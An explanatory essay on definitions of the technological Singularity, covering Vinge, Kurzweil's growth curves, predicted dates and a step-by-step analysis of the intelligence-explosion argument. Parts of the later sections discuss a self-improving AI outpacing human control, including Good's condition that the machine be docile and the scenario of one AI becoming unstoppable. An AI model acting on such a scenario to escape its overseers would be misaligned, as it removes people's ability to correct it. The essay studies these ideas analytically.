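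Some of the commentators questioned whether people would be as helpless as the strong claim suggests. Vinge liked to say that people would understand superhumans about as well as goldfish understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they apparently can't think abstractly at all, whereas people have language and can reason about minds very different from their own. Damien Sullivan compared people with computers that can run any program, given enough time and memory. He thought a broad-minded human could in principle follow anything a superhuman mind worked out.

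The weak point in Sullivan's argument is the time that understanding would take. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would get through millennia of thought in a day, and a person would need millennia to follow it step by step. People could understand its ideas, but not soon enough to predict what it would do next.

Hal Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, took the animal comparison more literally. Insects probably don't understand anything, but their instincts contain a model of the world, and Finney thought this model copes reasonably well with people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom do try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live off people very successfully without predicting anything else about them. People might likewise predict a few simple things about superhumans while missing nearly everything that mattered to the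 superhumans.

Finney's comparison is too encouraging because its examples are survivors. Natural selection shaped their instincts over many generations, and the insects whose instincts failed died. A cockroach can't use its model to predict a new insecticide. People who met a superhuman mind for the first time might not get many attempts at predicting what it would do.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human level of understanding is enough to grasp higher levels in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he had found the more moderate view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He could now imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's, but whose vast unconscious processing supplied "extraordinarily good 'intuition'". He found this fairly easy to imagine because people already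 rely on unconscious processes for much of what they do.

On 7 September Hanson wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and that he found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable". Nine days later he concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", which was not specific enough to support a focused discussion. This vagueness was part of the reason the weaker claim had survived the criticism.

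### Is the stock market a singularity?

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for the idea of "smart contracts", was on Hanson's list of invitees but not among the thirteen who sent comments. He objected that by this definition the stock market is a permanent singularity. Traders can't reliably predict tomorrow's share prices, because prices already reflect what other traders expect. If everyone knew that a share would rise 10% tomorrow, they would buy it today until the expected gain disappeared.

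According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, some critics hold that a version of the Singularity has already happened, since earlier generations could not have predicted a world of mobile phones and the Internet. Alexander Chislenko, one of Hanson's commentators, thought that most people could already no longer follow the development of civilisation.

One reply is that the market is unpredictable only in a narrow way. An investor who can't predict whether a share will rise tomorrow can still predict that the exchange will open and that a fund tracking the whole market will earn roughly the market's average return. Vinge's claim covers far more than prices. But this reply makes the limit on prediction a matter of degree, so anyone using the definition has to say how much unpredictability counts as a Singularity.

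Another reply is that the cause of the unpredictability matters. Markets are unpredictable because ordinary people are trying to outguess each other, and a visitor from ancient Rome could learn how that works, though a goldfish could not. On Vinge's account, humans could not explain or predict a world shaped by superhumans.

This second reply is better, but it relies on the first definition. If only superhuman minds can produce the right kind of unpredictability, their arrival identifies the Singularity, and the failure of prediction may or may not follow. Bostrom had asked what people would say if superintelligence arrived and the future turned out to be predictable. They could say that no singularity had occurred, or that one had and Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom considered the choice purely verbal, and thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part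 of the definition, because doing so created "a mental block".

### The black-hole comparison

In 2011 a draft FAQ on LessWrong credited Vinge's 1993 paper with the phrase "event horizon" and a comparison to a black hole. Commenters correctly objected that the paper contains neither. The black-hole comparison comes from Vinge's 1983 column in *Omni*, a scan of which Danaylov (2012) posted in *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*. The passage, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*, refers to the centre of a black hole, which is the singularity itself, rather than to the event horizon.

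People may have come to associate the term "event horizon" with Vinge because of the magazine version of his paper, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Stewart Brand, who guest-edited that issue of *Whole Earth Review*, described in his introduction a metaphorical "event horizon" beyond which everything becomes unrecognisable.

The two terms describe different parts of a black hole. The event horizon is the boundary around the region from which nothing, including light, can escape. General relativity works well at the horizon. For example, the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way has a mass of about four million suns. An astronaut two metres tall who fell feet first through its horizon would feel a difference in gravity between head and feet of about 0.0013 metres per second squared, less than a seven-thousandth of gravity on Earth. The theory also predicts that the astronaut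 would reach the centre within about a minute, and that the stretching force would become lethal on the way.

Outsiders cannot see past a black hole's horizon, but they can still calculate what happens inside. Prediction fails only at the singularity at the centre, where the theory used for the calculation gives infinite values and no longer works. The Long Now Foundation quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as writing that at the singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down". Vinge claimed that people's models fail, so the singularity was the right part of the black hole for his comparison.

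The word "horizon" does fit one aspect of the idea better. Mike Lorrey, a subscriber to the Extropians list, argued that people who became more intelligent would also see further ahead, so the limit would keep moving away and nobody would reach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might reasonably see the change as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", because he expected a change about as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and because "horizon" suggests that the same person exists on both sides. He pointed out that although a child develops from an embryo, it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely crossed a horizon.

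When Peter McCluskey, another commentator, proposed "the transcendence" as a replacement, Vinge said that the greatest weakness of his own term was probably its suggestion that something becomes infinite. He explained that he had in mind the sense from general relativity, a place where a simple model fails "and some more complicated description is necessary". Physicists hope that a quantum theory of gravity will supply that description for the centre of a black hole. Read this way, the metaphor supports only the weak claim, because a better theory of minds might still let people predict part of what superhumans will do.

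## The definition as accelerating technological change

Ray Kurzweil defined the Singularity by the speed of technological change, and he thought people could say a good deal about life after it. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes technological change so rapid and profound that it would be "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he called the Singularity a "future period" in which the pace of technology transforms human life irreversibly. Neither definition mentions smarter-than-human minds. Kurzweil expected such minds, mostly as people merged with their machines, but he treated them as one stage of an acceleration that began with the first living cells.

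### Kurzweil's curves

The acceleration comes from a feedback loop in which engineers use today's computers to design better ones, then use those to design the next generation. Kurzweil added a second feedback loop, in which cheaper computing attracts more money. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in revenue by 2005.

Kurzweil's best evidence was a plot of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, showing how many instructions per second each offered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected the law to end by 2019, when three-dimensional circuits would take over.

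The speed per dollar of the 49 machines curved upwards on a chart where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. A ten-thousandfold improvement takes forty years at the first of those rates and thirteen at the last.

Kurzweil also claimed, much more loosely, that the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. That figure follows if each decade's final rate applies to the whole decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The claim is harder to check than one about a computer's speed or price because progress in general has no agreed unit.

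Kurzweil also wrote that the whole twentieth century amounted to twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, that the next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, and that the twenty after that would take seven. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objected that this sequence soon becomes absurd. If the time halved at every step, the steps would add up to 28 years, and infinite progress would arrive in 2028. The objection applies to Kurzweil's round numbers but not to his rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that rule, the third step would take about four and a half years and the fourth about three and a half, and the total time would keep growing without limit.

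### Three kinds of growth

Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year. In double-exponential growth, that percentage grows exponentially. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage is proportional to the size of the quantity, so when the quantity is ten times as large, the percentage is ten times as high.

The functions 2^t, 2^(2^t − 1) and 10/(10 − t) are examples of the three. Each equals 1 at t = 0.

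| t | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 2,147,483,648 | 2 |
| 9 | 512 | a 154-digit number | 10 |
| 9.9 | 955 | a 288-digit number | 100 |
| 10 | 1,024 | a 308-digit number | no value (infinite) |
| 11 | 2,048 | a 617-digit number | the formula no longer applies |

The hyperbola stays below the exponential until t is about 9.99, but it is the only one of the three curves that becomes infinite in a finite time. Its first doubling takes 5 units of time, its second 2.5 and its third 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10 units. The double exponential's doublings also get shorter, taking 1 unit, then 0.58, then 0.42, but the total time they take grows without limit, so only finitely many fit into any finite time.

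Kurzweil used the curve 1/x to explain the word "singularity", but he wrote that in technology "the growth rates remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". The growth rate also stays finite in the formula he fitted to the 49 machines, which gives the calculations per second that $1,000 buys as 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and about four months in 2100, but it never reaches zero.

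He also derived the curve from a simple model. Computer power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and this knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing that people do. With a fixed number of computers, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the result is double-exponential. (Kurzweil's essay simplifies the solution to a formula with t² in the exponent, which is a slip, because the growth rate would then rise only in a straight line.)

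Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found a weakness in this model. In it, spending on computers rises independently of what the computers achieve. If better technology also made the economy richer and so increased that spending, the model would reach infinity at a finite date.

If knowledge x grows at a rate proportional to x^φ, growth is exponential when φ is exactly 1, and x becomes infinite in finite time when φ is even slightly larger. For example, if x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x^1.1, it becomes infinite at t = 10, when an exponential that started at the same rate has reached only about 22,000. In an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said that an exponent above 1 was hard to justify in theory. He also thought infinite information unlikely, and his rates stay finite because he built that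 assumption into the model.

World population shows what can happen when a real quantity follows a hyperbola. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 population estimates covering nearly two thousand years, and the curve became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. In *News just in*, the mathematician Hart (2026) explains that people, unlike bacteria, can think, so more people have more ideas, and better technology then supports a still larger population. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, recounts that under the formula the doubling time would have shrunk to five years in 2016 and to six months in late 2025.

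The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. The biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says the calculation had a margin of five and a half years either way. When the date came, the world had a little over eight billion people. Population left the predicted curve in about 1970 according to Sandberg, and in the 1990s according to Shendruk. Sandberg takes an infinite value in a growth model as a sign that something outside the model will take over near that date, as falling birth rates did here, and he doesn't think it makes the model worthless.

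### Who chose the milestones?

For technology in general, Kurzweil relied on charts of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He plotted the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, with both scales logarithmic. The points fell close to a straight line, a pattern he called exponential acceleration.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalysed one of Kurzweil's lists and found that the number of milestones per year closely follows the hyperbola 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year. The formula gives about one milestone per millennium around AD 29 and one per century around 1829. It becomes infinite in 2029, a mathematical singularity that Kurzweil did not notice and that his theory rules out. Korotayev doesn't expect infinite progress either, and interprets 2029 as the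 start of a long slowdown.

Critics replied that the apparent acceleration in Kurzweil's charts may come from how people remember and choose events. People know more about recent events and consider them more important, as Sandberg notes, and it is easy to pick events that fit the trend. If a historian lists ten events from the last century, ten from the nine centuries before it and ten from the nine millennia before those, the typical gaps will be 10, 90 and 900 years. These gaps produce Kurzweil's straight line whatever actually happened. A historian who chose events the same way in 1500 would have found progress accelerating towards a climax soon after that date.

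Kurzweil answered that the line does not depend on his choices, since he found the same trend when he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This addresses the suspicion that he picked convenient events, but not a bias that all the compilers share. Averaging fifteen lists by people who remember recent centuries best will preserve that bias. The lists also overlap, and two of them came from the physicist Theodore Modis.

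Modis was Kurzweil's most persistent critic. In *The Singularity Myth* (2005), he accused Kurzweil of failing to define terms precisely, check data and estimate uncertainties. He had concluded from much the same milestones that change was following an S-shaped curve and was now about halfway up. Two decades later, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he reported that an exponential trend would have produced milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. His own curve put the next one around 2033. But this test also depends on who decides what counts as a milestone, and a less sceptical judge might have accepted the advances in AI during those years.

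### Technologies that level off

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis argued that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth usually follows a logistic curve, or S-curve, given by M/(1 + e^(−a(t − t0))), where M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t0 is the midpoint. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly at first and stop when the grass runs out.

The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential. When the S-curve is at 13% of its ceiling, the exponential is only 15% higher, but when the S-curve is at half its ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. Total oil production in the United States fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951 and then fell below it. An observer in 1950 who looked only at the curve would have had little reason to expect the change.

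Kurzweil agreed that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argued that when one approaches its limit, inventors move to another, and the successive S-curves together produce continued exponential growth. Computing had already gone through four such shifts by 2001. He accepted that matter and energy set a final limit on computation, but he did not expect anyone to come near it this century.

According to Modis, a chain of S-curves also levels off, because the small curves fit inside a large one. This is a fair warning, but predicting when growth will level off requires finding the large curve's ceiling, and it is as easy to mistake a temporary obstacle for a ceiling as to mistake an S-curve for an exponential. His own attempts show the difficulty. He estimated that outside the United States and the European Union, Internet use would rise from 18% of the population to a ceiling of 33%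 in ten years, with a new wave of growth later. In fact growth continued without the lull, and by 2025 around three-quarters of the world's people were online.

### The moment of fastest progress

An exponential curve has no special point at which to place a Singularity. Kurzweil wrote of a "knee of the curve", where growth becomes noticeable, but its position depends on the scale of the chart. A graph of 2^t that ends at t = 10 seems to turn upwards at about 7, and one that ends at t = 100 seems to turn at about 97. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, that this sort of illusion will always make a Singularity appear to be about to happen.

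Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that the metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, not to a point of infinity, and that seeing past the horizon is "difficult rather than impossible". This is close to the weak version of Vinge's claim, and it gives up the idea that the curve itself shows when the Singularity occurs.

The Extropians defined the Singularity as the point halfway up an S-curve, where growth is fastest. Hibbert, Eder and colleagues reasoned in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* that progress speeds up because each new technology supports more people and therefore more inventors, but that it must eventually slow down as it approaches fundamental limits like the speed of light. At some time in between, progress will be at its fastest, which can happen only once in history.

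This definition is almost impossible to refute, because any history in which the pace of progress rises and later falls has a moment when progress is fastest, even if nobody ever builds a smarter mind and life changes little. People could recognise that moment only afterwards. One study in Sandberg's survey treats the history of physics as an S-curve and finds its midpoint in 1925.

The FAQ's date for the Singularity has little to do with its definition. The FAQ reports that most people guessed about 2035 for the "near edge", and supports this by estimating when computers will match human brainpower. The brain was about 50,000 times as powerful as the computers an engineer's salary could buy in 1998, and sixteen doublings at two years each would make up the difference by 2030. Much faster progress might begin when computers match the brain, in which case the peak would come later.

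### Three schools and one forecast

By 2007 people were mixing these ideas so freely that Yudkowsky complained of "Singularity paste". In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky (2007) separated three lines of argument and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
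| Event Horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future much stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can improve intelligence further | Each improvement sets off more than one other, and intelligence quickly rises far beyond the human level |

The core claims support each other because accelerating technology will probably bring smarter minds sooner, and those minds would speed up technology and make the future stranger. The strong claims conflict, as one forecast shows. Kurzweil's formula implies that in 2099, $1,000 will buy about 3 × 10^57 calculations per second, more than 10^31 times his estimate for all human brains combined.

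Someone who accepts the strong claim about accelerating change can defend that number as roughly right. On this view, smarter-than-human machines are one more product of the curve, which continues after they arrive just as it did after the transistor.

A strong believer in the event horizon must reject the forecast and any alternative number. On this view, superhuman minds would have been making the important decisions for decades by 2099, and people today cannot know whether those minds would want computers or use money.

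A strong intelligence explosion would also make the forecast wrong. The curve describes progress made by people thinking at human speed. Once the designers are machines that think far faster and keep improving themselves, progress should outpace the curve and reach physical limits long before 2099. Kurzweil's number would then be reached decades before his date, or never if the physical limits lie below it. This argument also contradicts the strong event horizon, since it predicts something about what superhuman minds will do.

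The three core claims together imply only that computers in 2099 will be far better than a straight-line projection suggests, and that people would find that world very strange. They don't give a number, so Kurzweil's followers need the strong claim to support their dates. Sandberg observed that historical growth data probably can't support or refute either of the other two schools. Even a curve that closely fits the last century's computers is little evidence of what will happen once computers do the inventing.

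### Are there really three?

Sandberg found nine meanings of the word in the literature. They include accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the prediction horizon. The other six are:

- technology that helps people develop better technology
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humans
- a crisis caused by growing complexity
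- the point of fastest progress
- infinite progress in a finite time, which Sandberg thought few people, if any, found plausible

He nevertheless saw three major groupings, the same as Yudkowsky's. To get there he treated superintelligence as the outcome of an intelligence explosion. The Singularity Institute's original definition had kept the two apart, since it required only one smarter mind and no feedback. Yudkowsky's list of 2007 therefore has no separate place for the definition he had used in 2000. His reason for leaving out the Extropian version applies to it as well. He wanted each school to have premises and a conclusion, and a bare definition has neither. (He also mentioned a mocking popular sense, which he did not count as a school.)

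Hanson's work on economic history is harder to fit into the three definitions of the singularity. He found that world output over the last two million years looks like a series of exponential periods, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Growth was fairly steady within each period and sped up by a factor of 100 or more in the short transitions between them. These two transitions were singularities of a kind, but they didn't involve superhuman minds or follow a smooth curve. Another transition of the same size would make the economy double every nine to sixteen days.

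Roughly three arguments about the Singularity attracted a following, but people have used the word in more than three senses. Even within one school, people can disagree about whether the change will involve a single machine or the whole economy, and whether it will take hours or generations.

### The predicted dates

The best-known dates stood as follows in December 2026:

| Source | Prediction or target | Date | December 2026 |
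|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Four years left |
| *The Plan to Singularity*, 2000 | A seed AI | 2010, preferably 2005 | Missed |
| Hibbert and colleagues, about 1998 | "Near edge" of the Singularity | About 2035 | Open |
| Kurzweil | AI at human level | 2029 | Three years left |
| Kurzweil | The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

An estimate of 2021, based on shrinking doubling times, has also passed. The missed target of 2005 to 2010 is weaker evidence about forecasting than it seems, because Yudkowsky chose it out of fear of a nanotechnology war, which has not happened either, and not as his best guess.

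Vinge's range and Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 will both be tested over the same few years. *The Six Epochs* predicted that computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation, by the end of the 2020s. Chatbots have already passed short versions of it. Kurzweil has also made a much stronger prediction for 2029, that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him. The models of 2026 still fail some visual questions that most people find easy, so they can't yet do everything a person can.

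Opinion is divided on how many years remain. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive in 2027 because AI was speeding up research. A month earlier, the economist Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, compared superhuman AI to fusion power and put it twenty years away. Kurzweil's date looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2005, when neither the hardware nor the software existed.

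Developers produced the software by a method that neither Kurzweil nor his critics had favoured. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in 2011 that human-level AI would not come by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarises his argument that developers would have to understand the brain in detail, duplicate one or create an equivalent from scratch, and that a detailed understanding by 2045 was unlikely. Kurzweil had called copying the brain's design the "most compelling scenario". Developers instead trained large neural networks on text and other data, with little help from brain scans. Allen may have been right about the pace of neuroscience, but that pace is no longer much reason to doubt that human-level AI will come by 2045.

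In September 2026, Kurzweil still stood by both 2029 and 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026). The Hungarian report says human intelligence could grow up to a millionfold by 2045, whereas *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as predicting a billionfold increase by the same year. At one doubling a year, that thousandfold difference equals about ten years of growth.

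## The intelligence-explosion argument, step by step

Good published the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He reasoned that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. An intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good then called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", on the condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out the condition when they quote him. He seems to have expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine, which works only if it is already cooperative. The condition doesn't affect whether the explosion happens, since a disobedient machine could design successors just as well as a docile one.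 Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also separated the question of whether an explosion happens from the question of whether a very powerful AI is good or bad, which he wrote depends strictly on its goals.

Good's reasoning has four steps:

1. People build a machine, A, that is better than any person at designing machines.
2. A can therefore design a machine, B, that is better than anything people could design, including A.
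3. B is better than A at designing machines, so it can design a still better machine, C.
4. The series continues until its machines are far more intelligent than people.

The last step doesn't follow from the others, because a series can keep rising without passing a fixed limit. If B is half a unit better than A, C is a quarter of a unit better than B, and each later gain is half the one before, no machine in the series is a full unit better than A. Good also needed the premise that the gains do not shrink too quickly, and he gave no argument for it in the passage.

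### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers stated that premise openly in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that:

- There will be AI before long.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon afterwards.
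- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon afterwards.
- So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allowed "before long" to mean centuries and "soon afterwards" to mean decades. He also qualified every premise with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something such as a war or a decision not to build the machines gets in the way.

He supported the move from AI to AI+ with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can improve to get a more intelligent result. Having a child reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the method to produce a superhuman. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible, since developers can add computing power or improve the algorithm.

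The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. This step assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. After 50 generations, the latest machine is 117 times as intelligent as the first, if intelligence has a scale on which such numbers make sense. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began. A critic who rejects proportionality can therefore reject the explosion while accepting that machines will surpass people and design their own successors.

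### Seed AI

Good began with a machine that was already better than people at everything. The Singularity Institute's version in the early 2000s, seed AI, could begin well below human level. Its programmers would give it the ability to understand and change its own code. At first, they would do most of the work of improving it. As the program got better, it would take over more of that work, until it no longer needed them.

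A seed AI would have to become better at finding improvements, which rewriting its own code does not guarantee. An optimising compiler, for example, makes other programs run faster. If its developers run it on its own code, it gets faster too, but it still optimises programs in exactly the same way, so running it on itself again gains nothing.

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO, a program of the late 1970s and early 1980s, came closer. It used rules of thumb, some of which could modify other rules and themselves. With Lenat's guidance, it designed fleets that won a US tournament for a space-war game in 1981 and 1982, but it did not keep improving itself without him.

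A seed AI, in the original sense, understands and rewrites its own internal workings. The AI models of 2026 instead write code and run experiments that help a company's staff train the next model, so the feedback loop includes a whole research organisation and its data centres. The argument still applies to such a loop, but each round takes as long as training a new model.

### The chain reaction

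Yudkowsky illustrated the argument with a nuclear reactor, though he warned that this wasn't an argument by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. The average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round is called k. For AI, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

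If each improvement leads to k more, one improvement yields a total of 1 + k + k² + k³ + …, counting itself. When k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 for k = 0.5, 10 for k = 0.9, and 100 for k = 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. At k = 1.1, it passes 1,200 after 50 rounds.

When k is close to 1, a small change in k changes the total enormously, so knowing that k is "about 1" isn't much use. An estimate of 0.95, plus or minus 0.1, covers everything from a total of less than 7 to an endless chain.

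The speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on k. Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining reaction in Chicago in December 1942, with k at 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, so the team had plenty of time to shut the reactor down, which it did after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow because 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 without the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Doubling would still have taken about 1,156 rounds, but each round would have been more than a thousand times shorter.

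Yudkowsky sorted opinions about AI by their value of k. He called k below 1 an "intelligence fizzle", k slightly above 1 an "intelligence combustion", and k far above 1, with very short rounds, an "intelligence explosion".

### The growth equation

The chain reaction counts improvements. A growth equation describes how fast intelligence rises when it is also what drives the rise:

dI/dt = cI^p

Here I is intelligence, t is time, and c is a constant that sets the initial pace. Smarter designers do more research, which raises the exponent p, but the easy improvements run out, which lowers it. If doubling I doubles the research but makes the next gain 1.41 times as hard, progress is only 1.41 times as fast, so p is 0.5.

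For p = 2, the equation is easiest to solve in terms of 1/I. The rate of change of 1/I is −(1/I²) × dI/dt = −(1/I²) × cI² = −c, so 1/I falls at a constant rate. If 1/I starts at 1, it reaches zero after 1/c years, when I becomes infinite. With c = 0.1 per year, this takes ten years.

The table starts every curve at I = 1 with c = 0.1 per year.

| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
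| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | infinite |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | 1,024 | – |
| 100 | 36 | 22,026 | infinite | – |

As in the equation for the growth of knowledge, growth is exponential when p is exactly 1 and becomes infinite at a finite date when p is greater than 1. When p is less than 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

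The curves for p = 0.5, p = 1 and p = 1.1 look much the same for the first ten years but are far apart by year 50. Unless p is well above 1, a short record of progress is therefore not enough to tell steady growth from an explosion.

### Diminishing returns

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, used chess to argue that p may be very low. In a 2018 post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he observed that computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades and that chess algorithms had also improved exponentially. Yet the ratings of the best chess programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years. If designing machines is like chess, he reasoned, the rate of progress depends on the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence at time T then grows like T log T, barely faster than a straight line. He couldn't prove that machine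 design works this way but found it very plausible.

Felten's straight line depends on how one measures skill. The chess rating scale is logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points multiplies a player's odds by ten. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, which is exponential growth. The chess programs of those decades did not design their successors, and neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a stronger mind would be at designing its successor, which the intelligence-explosion argument depends on.

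Yudkowsky gave a similar example in which self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose an amount of work w improves an AI by log(w), and the AI adds that gain to its next round of work. If w is 1,000, the gain, using the natural logarithm, is 6.908 in the first round and 6.915 in the second, after which it hardly changes. In a world like this, millions of copies of von Neumann would accomplish only slightly more than one.

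Yudkowsky countered this with his earlier argument that smarter brains had not become harder to evolve. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". The evidence also comes from natural selection, which improves brains very differently from the way an engineer would.

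His other argument was that people have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. If people with fixed brains have produced roughly exponential growth, with p near 1, then an AI that could also improve its own thinking would add another source of growth and might push p above 1. This is a good reason to expect faster growth than in the past, but it depends on the assumption that human progress would have stayed exponential without a growing population and rising research spending.

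In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Thorstad doubted that assumption. He compared research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. In computing, Moore's law held from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of eighteen. Thorstad argued that the problem comes from the subject rather than the researchers, so AIs doing research would face it too. Even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement.

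But the chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Since progress stayed steady while productivity fell eighteenfold, research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or roughly 4.2 doublings. At one doubling every two years, chip performance doubled about 21.5 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If better chips could supply the extra research effort, that ratio would be more than enough to make progress accelerate. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) also gives a figure of about five for computing power per dollar.

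An explosion can therefore happen even while productivity falls, as long as each round of progress adds more research effort than the next round needs. Thorstad's objection is stronger when applied to how long this can last, because anyone who predicts a machine as far above people as people are above mice has to assume that the returns stay high over a range nobody has observed.

### One machine or a whole economy?

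Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the intelligence explosion in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson argued from economic history. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow much faster, but no small group kept the gains to itself, because people traded, copied each other and moved. He thought AI would likewise need many tools and pieces of knowledge, and that a project that shared and bought them would outpace one that tried to make everything itself.

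Yudkowsky replied that none of those earlier changes had altered the human brain. A single AI that could improve its own design might go from unimpressive to unstoppable before competitors could copy it. If so, the history of farming and industry would be a poor guide to what would happen.

In 2013 Yudkowsky described a "combustion" case, with k just above 1, and attributed it roughly to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed the description. In this case, any single AI contributes only a tiny part of the progress made by an economy of seven billion people. AI gradually takes over more of the work, and growth speeds up slowly enough to give people some chance to react. Hanson himself estimated that the world economy's doubling time would eventually fall to between a month and a year. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the two men disagreed mainly about who would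 control the growth and how much warning others would have, and less about whether it would be enormous. Yudkowsky also objected that Hanson's equations covered copies of human minds but no minds smarter than a human.

Competition among AI companies has so far looked more like Hanson's picture. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun on LessWrong in 2024, compares companies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into a measure of general ability. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which put the company in the lead. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and it caught up. Neither company built a lead that kept growing. But people still directed the research at both companies, so we can't tell from this record what would happen if one company's AI could do the research alone.

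### Bottlenecks

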